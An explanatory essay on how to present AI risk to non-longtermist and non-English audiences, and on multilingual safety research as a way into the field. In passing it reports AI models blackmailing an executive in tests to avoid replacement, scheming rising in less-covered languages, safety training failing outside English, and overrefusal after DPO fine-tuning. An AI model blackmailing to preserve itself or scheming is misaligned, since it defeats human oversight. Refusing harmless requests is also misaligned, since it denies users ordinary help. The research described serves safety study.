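The case for working on AI risk doesn't depend on longtermism. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within a few decades, the expected toll is 80 million of the about eight billion people alive today, which is terrible even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. Longtermism matters more when the probability is tiny, because the risk then outweighs ordinary causes only if an enormous future population is counted. A speaker who believes the risk is substantial can therefore leave out longtermist ethics without weakening the argument.

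Some AI researchers also object that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as discrimination. The Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this by showing news headlines to 10,800 people in three online experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained a much greater concern. This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, at least for the public, but the experiments didn't test how governments divide their budgets or how researchers choose their subjects.

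No survey seems to cover how researchers in China or the German-speaking countries rate these framings. Surveys of effective altruists can't fill the gap because they leave out anyone the movement repelled, and the German organizer's survey was about a word rather than the framings.

### Dropping the name

An organizer who follows Lao Mein's advice still has to decide what to say about funding, because much of the money for AI safety comes from people connected with effective altruism. A group in Beijing or Berlin that takes this money can present AI risk without mentioning the movement, but journalists can find the grant because Open Philanthropy publishes many of its grants online. The discovery of a hidden connection would give hostile German newspapers a better story than the movement's philosophy did, and in China it would seem to confirm the suspicion that AI safety is a foreign plot.

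A group can avoid this by naming its funders on its website and leaving longtermism out of its lectures. An engineer who comes to hear about interpretability can then learn who funded the lecture without having to share their views.

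## AI risk in the language of rights, precaution and development

An organizer who leaves longtermism out of a lecture on AI risk still has to explain why the risk matters. Many audiences already have a moral vocabulary for judging new technologies. European lawyers talk about human rights and European regulators about precaution, while officials in Nairobi or New Delhi are more likely to talk about development. Some philosophers start from Ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African ethic centered on community.

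People developed these vocabularies for other problems, so an organizer who borrows one may leave out part of AI safety. They are most likely to leave out loss of human control, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down.

| Vocabulary | What counts as harm | Who owes a duty to whom | What should happen | Is loss of control covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Discrimination, censorship, decisions that people can't contest | States to the people AI affects | Risk assessments, complaints procedures, possible bans | Not by name |
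| Precaution | Serious harm that scientists can't yet confirm or rule out | Authorities to the public, and producers to authorities | Limits before proof, with regular review | Yes, if the evidence goes beyond conjecture |
| Development | Fraud, lost jobs, foreign dependence, missing out on AI | Governments to their citizens | Local institutions, skills, access to AI | Barely |
| Ubuntu | Damage to relationships and community | Members of a community to each other | Judging AI by its service to the community | Only by extension |

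### A human rights treaty

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its preamble mentions discrimination, surveillance and censorship.

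Governments must apply the treaty to their own authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, they can apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". If an AI system could significantly affect people's rights, those people must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions, and must have an authority to complain to. Governments must also assess risks by severity and probability, require testing before first use where appropriate, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights.

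The treaty does not mention loss of control, and its exemptions cover many of the situations that worry AI safety researchers. National defense is outside its scope, and governments don't have to apply it to national security work. The treaty also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. If a company lost control of a model during internal tests, a lawyer would have to argue that the tests met this condition for the treaty to apply.

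Even so, an organizer could explain loss of control to human rights lawyers fairly easily. The right to contest a decision is worth little if the authority that loses the case can't change what its AI system does. The European Court of Human Rights has also applied rights to dangers that build up over decades, ruling in 2024 that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change. But AI researchers lack the broad agreement about loss of control that climate scientists have about climate change. In a Council of Europe brochure, Secretary General Alain Berset writes that the law must also cover "the evolutions of AI still to come".

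The treaty's English and French texts are equally authentic. In the Council of Europe's bilingual edition, the English article on "transparency and oversight" becomes *transparence et contrôle*. French speakers mostly use *contrôle* to mean checking, but it can also mean control. A French lawyer could therefore find a hint of the control problem in an article that an English lawyer would read as being only about supervision.

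### Precaution in EU law

The EU's treaties name the precautionary principle as a basis of environmental policy but don't define it. Judges and the European Commission worked out the details, often in disputes about food and health. Under the principle, authorities may restrict something before scientists have proved it harmful. In 1998, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ban on exporting British beef during the mad cow disease crisis, reasoning that the institutions did not have to wait until the danger was fully clear.

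The precautionary principle has limits. In 2002, a lower EU court upheld a ban on a Pfizer antibiotic in animal feed, but said that authorities can't base such a ban on a purely hypothetical risk. Authorities need the best scientific assessment available in the circumstances, though they may accept less risk when the possible harm is severe or irreversible. Under the European Commission's 2000 guidance, restrictions should also be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and change as evidence improves. Authorities can also make the producer supply the evidence, as they do with new medicines.

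*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 essay on AI and public discussion of risk, applies a similar rule to advanced AI. The worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. The essay responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. It also criticizes a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk".

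That phrase is almost identical to the EU court's test. A regulator who accepted the newspaper's description could not use the precautionary principle to restrict advanced AI, however terrible the outcome might be. The essay's rule supports paying attention to an unlikely disaster, and that requires less evidence than a ban. Under EU law, the argument would therefore depend on evidence about what AI systems do. In 2025, for example, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies blackmailed an executive in a simulated office to avoid being replaced. A skeptic can reply that the researchers built the scenario to provoke this, but the result is more than conjecture.

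The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four risks that makers of the most capable models should assess, along with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

Precaution also has an advantage over longtermism in Germany and France because it is already established there. The German term, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, comes from the country's environmental policy in the 1970s, and France wrote the principle into its constitution in 2005. But it may put off some engineers, who associate it with restrictions on genetically modified crops and could expect AI safety to mean stopping research.

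### An African agenda and a summit in New Delhi

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gives African examples of the three kinds of risk in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*: malicious use, malfunctions and harm to society as a whole. In Ghana, criminals use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile-money scams. Health and education tools may be unreliable because developers train most models on American and European data. The telecom company MTN introduced a chatbot that has affected the number of its call center staff, and several countries in the region had counted on outsourced office work for growth. Segun and colleagues also worry about Africa's reliance on American and Chinese companies for data centers and models.

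They argue that African governments have a duty to protect their most vulnerable citizens, and that the African Union should help governments negotiate fair terms with technology companies. They propose an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an annual African Union forum, and a system that detects AI-generated disinformation in more than 25 African languages. They would base all of this on human rights. Only 11 of the 41 African countries in one index showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

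Segun and colleagues include existential risks in their definition of AI safety, but they use the phrase "loss of control" only in the heading of a passage about drones, private military contractors, and armed groups that might seize AI weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* had listed loss of control as a malfunction, along with unreliability and bias, but their African agenda keeps only unreliability and bias in that category. They cite Anthropic's blackmail tests in a footnote, as a reason to doubt that language models will ever be reliable.

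This may be a choice of priorities. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and its governments have little say over how foreign companies train their models. But a country that depends on a foreign model is also vulnerable if the company that made it loses control of it. The proposed institute would try to get enough computing power to test the most advanced models, so it could add tests for loss of control without giving up its other work.

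The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) also discusses development, but more optimistically. The summit was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 and the first in the Global South, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The declaration treats unequal access to AI as the main problem, and its remedies are affordable computing, training, shared examples of useful applications and energy-efficient systems.

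The declaration adopted at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". A short passage covers security and trust, and in it the signatories recognize industry's voluntary measures. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, which places few obligations on anyone. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, more than 90 countries and organizations endorsed it, including China, Russia and the United States.

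The declaration from the first summit, signed by 28 countries and the EU in 2023, warned of possible catastrophic harm and of problems in controlling AI. Leaving those subjects out of the new declaration probably made it easier for governments to agree, although the later summit was also more open to poorer countries. An organizer in Delhi can use the new declaration to show that AI matters to India, but it gives a student no reason to work on alignment.

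### Ubuntu and the community

A common summary of Ubuntu is that a person is a person through other persons. According to *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ubuntu defines right actions as those that connect people rather than separate them. Harm therefore includes damage to relationships, and everyone in a community has duties to everyone else. The paper argues that current approaches to AI strengthen existing power structures, and that researchers should include social and collective reasoning in their idea of what AI is.

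The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has tried to turn Ubuntu into a moral theory with a single basic principle. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarizes a talk in which he considered whether to save one's mother or a stranger. Ubuntu favors saving the mother because of one's long relationship with her. Effective altruists usually try to give everyone's interests equal weight, so Ubuntu may appeal to people who find that approach cold.

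Ubuntu's implications for people who don't exist yet are less obvious. Some African philosophers, including Mogobe Ramose, count the yet-to-be-born as members of the community. On that view, a community has a reason to prevent its own extinction that doesn't depend on calculations about trillions of future people.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) describes an Ubuntu framework for governing AI in which personhood depends on how someone relates to a community and can be lost and regained. The framework could be extended to loss of control. Intelligence alone would not give an AI system moral standing. A system that deceived people or resisted correction would damage social harmony, so its developers would owe the community a system that its members could correct. But a system that had served people well for years might earn some standing, which would make shutting it down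 harder to justify.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues against building AI according to a single moral doctrine, because this would impose the doctrine on people who disagree. The objection applies to Ubuntu as much as to utilitarianism. An organizer also can't assume that African researchers think in terms of Ubuntu. Segun and 24 co-authors based their plan on human rights, and the Chinese engineers in the previous section had no plans to build Confucian AI.

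### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Some researchers think AI safety should adopt the language of rights, precaution and development because talk of extinction does damage. Regulators have limited time and funders have limited money, so attention to a dramatic future danger may divert resources from people AI already harms. Warnings about all-powerful AI may also help AI companies by making their products look more impressive. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one interviewee said that books like Bostrom's make catastrophe easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

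The same argument applies to recruitment. A researcher in Lagos who studies biased loan decisions might conclude that AI safety researchers consider this work unimportant. Others dislike the speculation, including the academics at the FAR.AI event described earlier, who had learned to distrust big claims about AI.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. Talk of existential risk may not have caused the investment boom, because ChatGPT could have caused both the boom and the worry. Hype also doesn't necessarily take attention away from current harms. But the paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract people from those harms.

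Critics worry that recasting AI risk in these terms leaves out the hardest problem, which is keeping AI systems under control. The texts above give them some support, since a government could follow the Council of Europe's treaty, the African agenda and the New Delhi declaration without ever testing whether an AI system would resist being shut down. New recruits might also keep working on the problems that attracted them, which would add people to AI safety without adding work on control.

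Both groups can be partly right, because a message that attracts more people may also attract them to different work. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) takes a middle position, arguing that the social and political effects of today's AI could make other existential risks worse. This gives someone who studies disinformation a reason to care about catastrophe without changing subjects, but it doesn't help an organizer who needs people to work on alignment itself.

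### Problems that both fields study

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety, all from before July 10, 2025, to look for common ground between the two fields. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they used an earlier collection and added papers from 35 organizations and some individual researchers.

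They first used software to find words and topics that tend to occur together, and drew up lists of risks and remedies from the results. One of them then read each title and abstract and assigned up to three categories. To find overlaps, this reader also chose categories from both fields' lists at once, and looked for safety papers that matched ethics categories and ethics papers that matched safety categories.

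| Shared problem | Typical question in AI ethics | Typical question in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a system does | Can people understand and challenge a decision? | Can researchers monitor and control the system? |
| Flawed tests | Does the test measure fairness? | Does the test reveal dangerous abilities? |
| Weak governance | Who is liable for harm? | Is the system reliable throughout its use? |
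| Changing data | Does the system stay fair? | Does the system keep working? |

Both fields also study malicious use, unclear sources of training data, and ways to learn what people value. Someone in Accra who investigates why a credit model rejects market traders could use some of the same methods as an AI safety researcher, such as finding the smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision. Organizers could recruit this person through the shared method before discussing extinction.

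Self-improving AI systems and secret cooperation between AI agents appear almost only in the safety papers, while climate effects and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision appear almost only in the ethics papers. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers hardly ever do. A course that taught only the shared topics would leave out much of the work on loss of control, which supports the worry about losing the hardest problem.

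Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list four ways the fields deal with each other: attacking the other side, ignoring the tension, working side by side without discussing it, and cooperating on shared problems while being open about disagreements. They recommend the last and warn that hostile arguments confuse and alienate newcomers. The warning is plausible, especially for someone who reads the arguments in a second language and misses the irony, but they studied papers and didn't ask any newcomers.

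On average, safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers over time. Some of this may come from language models making all scientific writing sound alike. The collection leaves out blog posts, so it misses much of the discussion on LessWrong, and the comparison isn't broken down by country.

### Experiments on framing

The headline experiments described in the previous section, from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), drew their participants from an online panel. All lived in the United States except half of those in one experiment, who lived in Britain. Comparison groups read headlines about present harms or benefits of AI, or no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

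Overall, headlines about catastrophe didn't reduce concern about present harms, but the results varied somewhat between experiments. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

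The closest test on researchers is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Participants rated nine statements about AI risk, read one of four texts, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, an older warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that didn't mention existential risk.

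None of the texts changed people's views significantly. Participants found Russell's the most convincing, which fits the Chinese experience with respected scientists as messengers. But only 87 people continued after the reading, or about 22 per text if evenly divided, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field also cites Vael Gates, who interviewed around 100 AI experts and found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by others in their field to philosophical texts.

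The survey gives mixed evidence on how much talk of extinction repels researchers. While 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But people who strongly dislike the subject may not have answered the email.

Many respondents were unfamiliar with ideas from AI safety. Of those surveyed, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or only heard of it. The term means the tendency of AI systems with different goals to pursue the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. People who knew the term were less likely to think that the risks are overstated. Field suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the skepticism. But worry could also lead people to read about AI safety, and the sample included AI safety researchers, who learn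 such terms for their job.

No experiment seems to have measured whether any framing brings researchers into AI safety. Hoes and Gilardi measured public opinion in two countries, and Field measured experts' beliefs and reported them by profession, not by country. No one appears to have compared the rights, precaution, development and Ubuntu framings, so advice about which one works in Brazil or Kenya is guesswork.

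A training program could test this by randomly sending each student one of two versions of the same invitation, one about losing control of AI and the other about protecting people's rights. If 2% of students normally apply, detecting a rise to 3% would take about 3,800 students per version, so several programs would have to combine their mailing lists. They would also have to follow the recruits for a year or two, because someone who applies to protect voters from deepfakes might not stay after spending a week learning about AI takeover.

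## Multilingual model safety as a way into the field

Speaking Telugu is a qualification in multilingual safety research, even though it doesn't help with writing a fellowship application in English. AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and protect private information, but they do most of this training and testing in English. A model may behave worse in another language, and a tester who speaks only English won't notice.

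Language models learn from huge amounts of text in many languages, then get much less training on how to behave. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) points out that only 3% of the examples Meta used to fine-tune its Llama 3 models were in languages other than English. A model can therefore learn enough Bengali to understand a harmful request without learning to refuse it in Bengali. This is an example of distributional shift, one of the problems listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

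### The XSafety benchmark

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, the first multilingual benchmark (standard set of test questions) for the safety of language models. It has 2,800 prompts on 14 kinds of safety problem, including crime, privacy and mental health. Each prompt exists in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and German.

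Most of the prompts came from a Chinese benchmark, so the researchers removed those that only made sense in China, such as a question about migrants and crime in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. They ran the rest through Google Translate and paid professional translators $3,000 to correct the results. The translators changed 15.5% of the translations in the first round and 3.4% in the second.

The researchers then counted unsafe answers from four models that were popular in 2023:

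| Model | English | Average of other languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 15.9% | Bengali (37.4%) |
| PaLM 2 | 10.3% | 18.7% | Japanese (29.9%) |
| Llama 2 | 14.6% | 23.6% | Hindi (36.5%) |
| Vicuna | 6.0% | 33.4% | Bengali (81.6%) |

ChatGPT judged all the open-ended answers after Google Translate had translated them into English. People checked 1,400 of its judgments and found that 88.5% were right. The 11.5% error rate is nearly as large as the gap between ChatGPT's English and French results, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The Bengali figures are probably too high for judging errors to explain.

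Telling ChatGPT to think in English and then answer in the user's language cut its unsafe answers in other languages by 42%. But *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) warns that instructions like this make models less useful in those languages.

### Research since 2023

Research on language model safety still concentrates on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024 at the main conferences and workshops on natural language processing. The number of safety papers that covered only English rose from five in 2020 to 83 in 2024. Researchers studied Chinese about a tenth as much as English, though the survey covers one family of conferences and probably misses some Chinese work.

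Three of the survey's five authors work at Cohere Labs, the research arm of a Canadian company that sells language models. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), also from Cohere, says the gap persists because many researchers lack computing power and safety tests often ignore differences in culture and dialect. It recommends that governments support new datasets, research and more openness from companies about the languages their models cover. Cohere would benefit from some of this, though outside researchers describe the same problem. According to *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* (2026), developers often add safety measures after a model has learned a language, and rely on translated data and smaller groups of human raters.

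Some 2026 research examines more than whether models refuse harmful requests. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that refusal tests miss cases where a model quietly agrees with a user's dangerous assumption. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) reports more scheming, meaning hidden pursuit of goals the developers didn't intend, in languages that made up less of a model's training text. If other researchers confirm this, English-only tests could underestimate the risk of losing control of a model.

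### What native speakers noticed

The most detailed look at individual languages comes from a joint exercise by government bodies in Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested two models in English, Cantonese, Mandarin, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay and Telugu. They translated over 6,000 prompts and had native speakers check the translations. A third model judged the answers, and human reviewers then judged them again.

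The two models tested were Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results were mostly somewhat worse in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%, but on privacy they were worse in English. In all ten languages, the models were weakest at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards. Gemma 2 is two generations behind Gemma 4, so these figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still warns that safety training can weaken outside English in its July 2026 brief on tests for weapons and cyber risks, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*.

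The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the judge accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though it went on to give harmful help.

A Farsi reviewer in Canada compared answers to the same prompts in English and Farsi. For a prompt about a neighbor making unlicensed firearms, the English answer advised avoiding the neighbor and telling the authorities, while the Farsi answer advised talking to the neighbor directly. When asked for defense ministry secrets, the models refused in both languages, but one Farsi answer also recommended sharing such information through messaging apps such as Telegram. The AI judge accepted these Farsi answers. Across 496 cases, the reviewer found 21 in which only the English answer was acceptable.

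Other differences didn't break the exercise's rules. In reply to a prompt about denying girls an education, the English answer strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi answer said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only subtly. The reviewer found the Farsi answer acceptable under the guidelines but thought it could reinforce sexist beliefs. It also came close to quiet agreement, which tests of refusal miss. The judge often overlooked refusals in Farsi because they came in the middle of an answer. Many Farsi speakers find a blunt refusal impolite, which may explain the placement.

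Some of the problems came from the prompts. One was a request for help violating the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016, so the Cantonese reviewer, applying Canadian law, found nothing illegal in it. Better translation would not have helped, because the mistake was in the English original. The Farsi prompts were in formal Farsi, which differs a lot from the language people use in chat.

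The Cantonese reviewer also found that the models rarely replied fully in Cantonese. One of them answered entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. In the Telugu test, when asked whether a man in Yokohama was someone's father, the model produced incomprehensible Telugu and then wrote in English about the actress Reese Witherspoon. That answer reveals no private information, but it would be odd to count it as a success for privacy, so the reviewers introduced a "not applicable" label for answers that were neither privacy failures nor successes.

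These examples are more informative than the exercise's averages. Most results came from a single run, and only one person reviewed the Farsi answers. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, which requires people who know the culture.

### Teaching a model to handle Singlish

Lim and colleagues went further and tried to make a model safer in Singlish, an English creole that draws on Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil. Five of the six researchers worked at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and the sixth at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. They started with SEA-Lion, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had been adapted to Southeast Asian languages but had no explicit safety training.

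Two of the researchers had collected the data for an earlier project, taking posts from a popular Singaporean forum and local subreddits. In one harmless post, a user asks how to look up a salary on Singpass, the government's login service. In a toxic one, a user sneers that most "sinkies" prefer cheap things to good ones. "Sinkie" is a derogatory word for a Singaporean that a tester in California probably wouldn't recognize.

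The researchers put each post into a prompt, such as a request to continue a conversation between two Singaporeans. For toxic posts, they gave GPT-4o a list of harmful Singlish terms to help it write refusals, and kept SEA-Lion's original answers as bad examples. For harmless posts, they kept SEA-Lion's original answers as good examples. They trained each version of the model on 25,000 examples.

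They compared three training methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT):** The model learns to imitate good answers.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO):** The model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other.
- **Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO):** The model learns from single answers that carry a "good" or "bad" label.

DPO and KTO both use the quantity *r* = log(*p*new / *p*old), where *p*old and *p*new are the probabilities that the model gives a certain answer before and after training. If training makes the answer more likely, *r* is positive. DPO increases the difference between *r* for the better answer and *r* for the worse one. KTO raises *r* for an answer labeled good and lowers it for one labeled bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers.

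This mattered because the harmless posts had only one answer each. KTO could learn from them, but DPO could only use the toxic posts, where refusing was always the better answer. The researchers tested each version on 12,500 toxic and 12,500 harmless prompts held out from training.

| Version of the model | Toxic answers to toxic prompts | Refusals of toxic prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
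|---|---|---|---|
| Original SEA-Lion | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on toxic prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

The DPO version refused more than two-thirds of the harmless prompts, which would make it useless to most Singaporeans. The last row shows that the data was mainly to blame, because KTO without harmless examples also taught the model to refuse too much. The team therefore needed people who could recognize ordinary Singlish as well as people who could spot insults.

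The paper's abstract claims a 99% reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of about 83%. In the table, the version trained with SFT and KTO refused 99.6% of toxic prompts, yet 8.7% of its answers counted as toxic, so at least 8.3% must have counted as both refusals and toxic answers. Some refusals may have repeated the offensive words, or the toxicity detector may have made mistakes. The two researchers who collected the data also built the detector, so an independent check would be useful.

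The training also helped with standard English. On a separate test about minority groups, toxic answers fell from 19.5% to 5.9%. Scores on general ability tests dropped by about 3%.

### Who gets to do this work

These projects offer several ways into the field, most of them outside Berkeley. Wang led the XSafety project as an intern at Tencent, and two of his six co-authors were also interns there. The Singlish researchers were mostly civil servants. For the joint exercise, Australia used experts from a national research agency, a university and three smaller organizations, according to its Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* came out of the ERA:AI Fellowship, so at least one AI safety program has accepted the topic.

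Zheng-Xin Yong, a researcher at Brown University and the lead author of the 2025 survey, has one of the clearest records of entering the field this way. In 2023, Yong and two colleagues presented a paper on GPT-4 and low-resource languages at a workshop in New Orleans. Researchers in the area now routinely cite that paper, and the survey appeared at a leading conference two years later. Yong and colleagues point to workshops as an easier place to publish multilingual safety research. But Yong is one successful case, and an unknown number of others may have tried the same route and given up.

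The work can also be cheap. Correcting the XSafety translations cost about $330 per language, and Lim and colleagues trained a small add-on to an existing model instead of training a new model. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) offers students and early-career researchers in the Global South a plan for doing this research with little computing power, and calls multilingual safety a question of participation as well as technology. Stanford HAI's *Mind the Language Gap* asks funders to subsidize computing and support programs that promote such research. Nobody seems to have counted the existing grants and jobs in multilingual safety, or tracked the people who entered the field through it.

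How much this work helps a speaker enter the field depends on their role. XSafety's translators worked for a commercial data company, and the paper doesn't list them as authors. In the joint exercise, the institutes that reviewed the answers also wrote the analysis for each language. Someone who helped write one of those analyses has a publication to show an employer, though they had to write it in English, as did everyone else mentioned in this section.

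### Reviewers who ask for another language

Researchers who study languages other than English may also face biased reviewers, apart from the bias against authors whose English sounds foreign. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* found far more bias in reviews of papers on a single non-English language than in reviews of papers on English. It also examined what the reviewers wrote.

The study drew on 15,645 reviews from natural language processing conferences. Experts labeled 529 comments, which the researchers used to choose the AI model that classified the rest. The researchers counted a comment as biased only if it ignored the paper's aims. Asking for more languages is fair if a paper claims its method works in every language, but not if it claims only to study Korean.

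| What reviewers did | Share of negative comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded more languages | 62.2% | Wanting a paper about Korean to test Japanese too |
| Dismissed the impact | 16.2% | Calling a study of Ancient Greek too narrow |
| Questioned the choice of language | 12.2% | Asking why a study covered only Sanskrit |
| Treated English as the standard | 9.5% | Suggesting English data because English is more widely useful |

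Of the 676 reviews of papers on a single non-English language, 71 (10.5%) contained negative bias. If reviewers' biases were independent, a paper with three reviewers would have about a 28% chance of at least one such review, compared with about 1% for a paper on English. Another 31 reviews praised the choice of language without engaging with the research, which doesn't help the author improve the paper.

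Newcomers may be especially exposed to this bias, because datasets and benchmarks are natural projects for someone with rare language skills. Papers presenting them had the highest rate of negative bias of any paper type (2.19%, against 0.66% for papers on new models). The study may underestimate the problem because the public reviews are mostly of accepted papers. It also doesn't show how often a biased comment led to a rejection, and AI safety workshops may treat these papers differently.

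### Getting stuck with one language

A newcomer who enters the field through work on Telugu may find that colleagues only ask them about Telugu. This is most likely for people who translate prompts or rate answers, since that work teaches them little about how models function. It is also the easiest part of multilingual safety work to automate. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), for example, aims to produce safety tests in more languages through better machine translation. Software may soon handle most of the wording, but people would still need to notice details such as an expired copyright.

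Tech Policy Press' *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* criticizes what it calls "performative multilingualism", in which companies add a language to a model without giving its speakers any control. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* against using languages in research without serving the people who speak them. A research team can avoid some of this by letting speakers choose the research questions, which would also give those speakers experience they could use elsewhere.

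People who design tests or train models learn skills that aren't tied to one language. The Singlish study's lesson that safety training needs harmless examples applies to English models too. The AI judge in the joint exercise also accepted some English answers that began with a warning and then helped with something harmful. Someone who discovered this problem in Telugu answers could go on to study AI judges in general.

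The move to general AI safety may be harder for people whose work concerns insults, privacy or copyright. These topics count as AI safety only under the broad definition, so a mentor who uses the narrow one might consider the Singlish study AI ethics. Research on scheming or weapons risks in other languages would count under either definition, but it probably requires more technical training and better access to powerful models.

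Covering several languages might also help. Of the reviews of papers that named more than one language, 4.2% contained bias, well below the rate for a single non-English language but more than ten times the rate for English. Adding languages takes more money and people, and it gives in to a demand that the peer-review study describes as unfair. For a Telugu speaker, though, working with Kiswahili and Malay speakers at two other institutes would be a way to meet people in the field.
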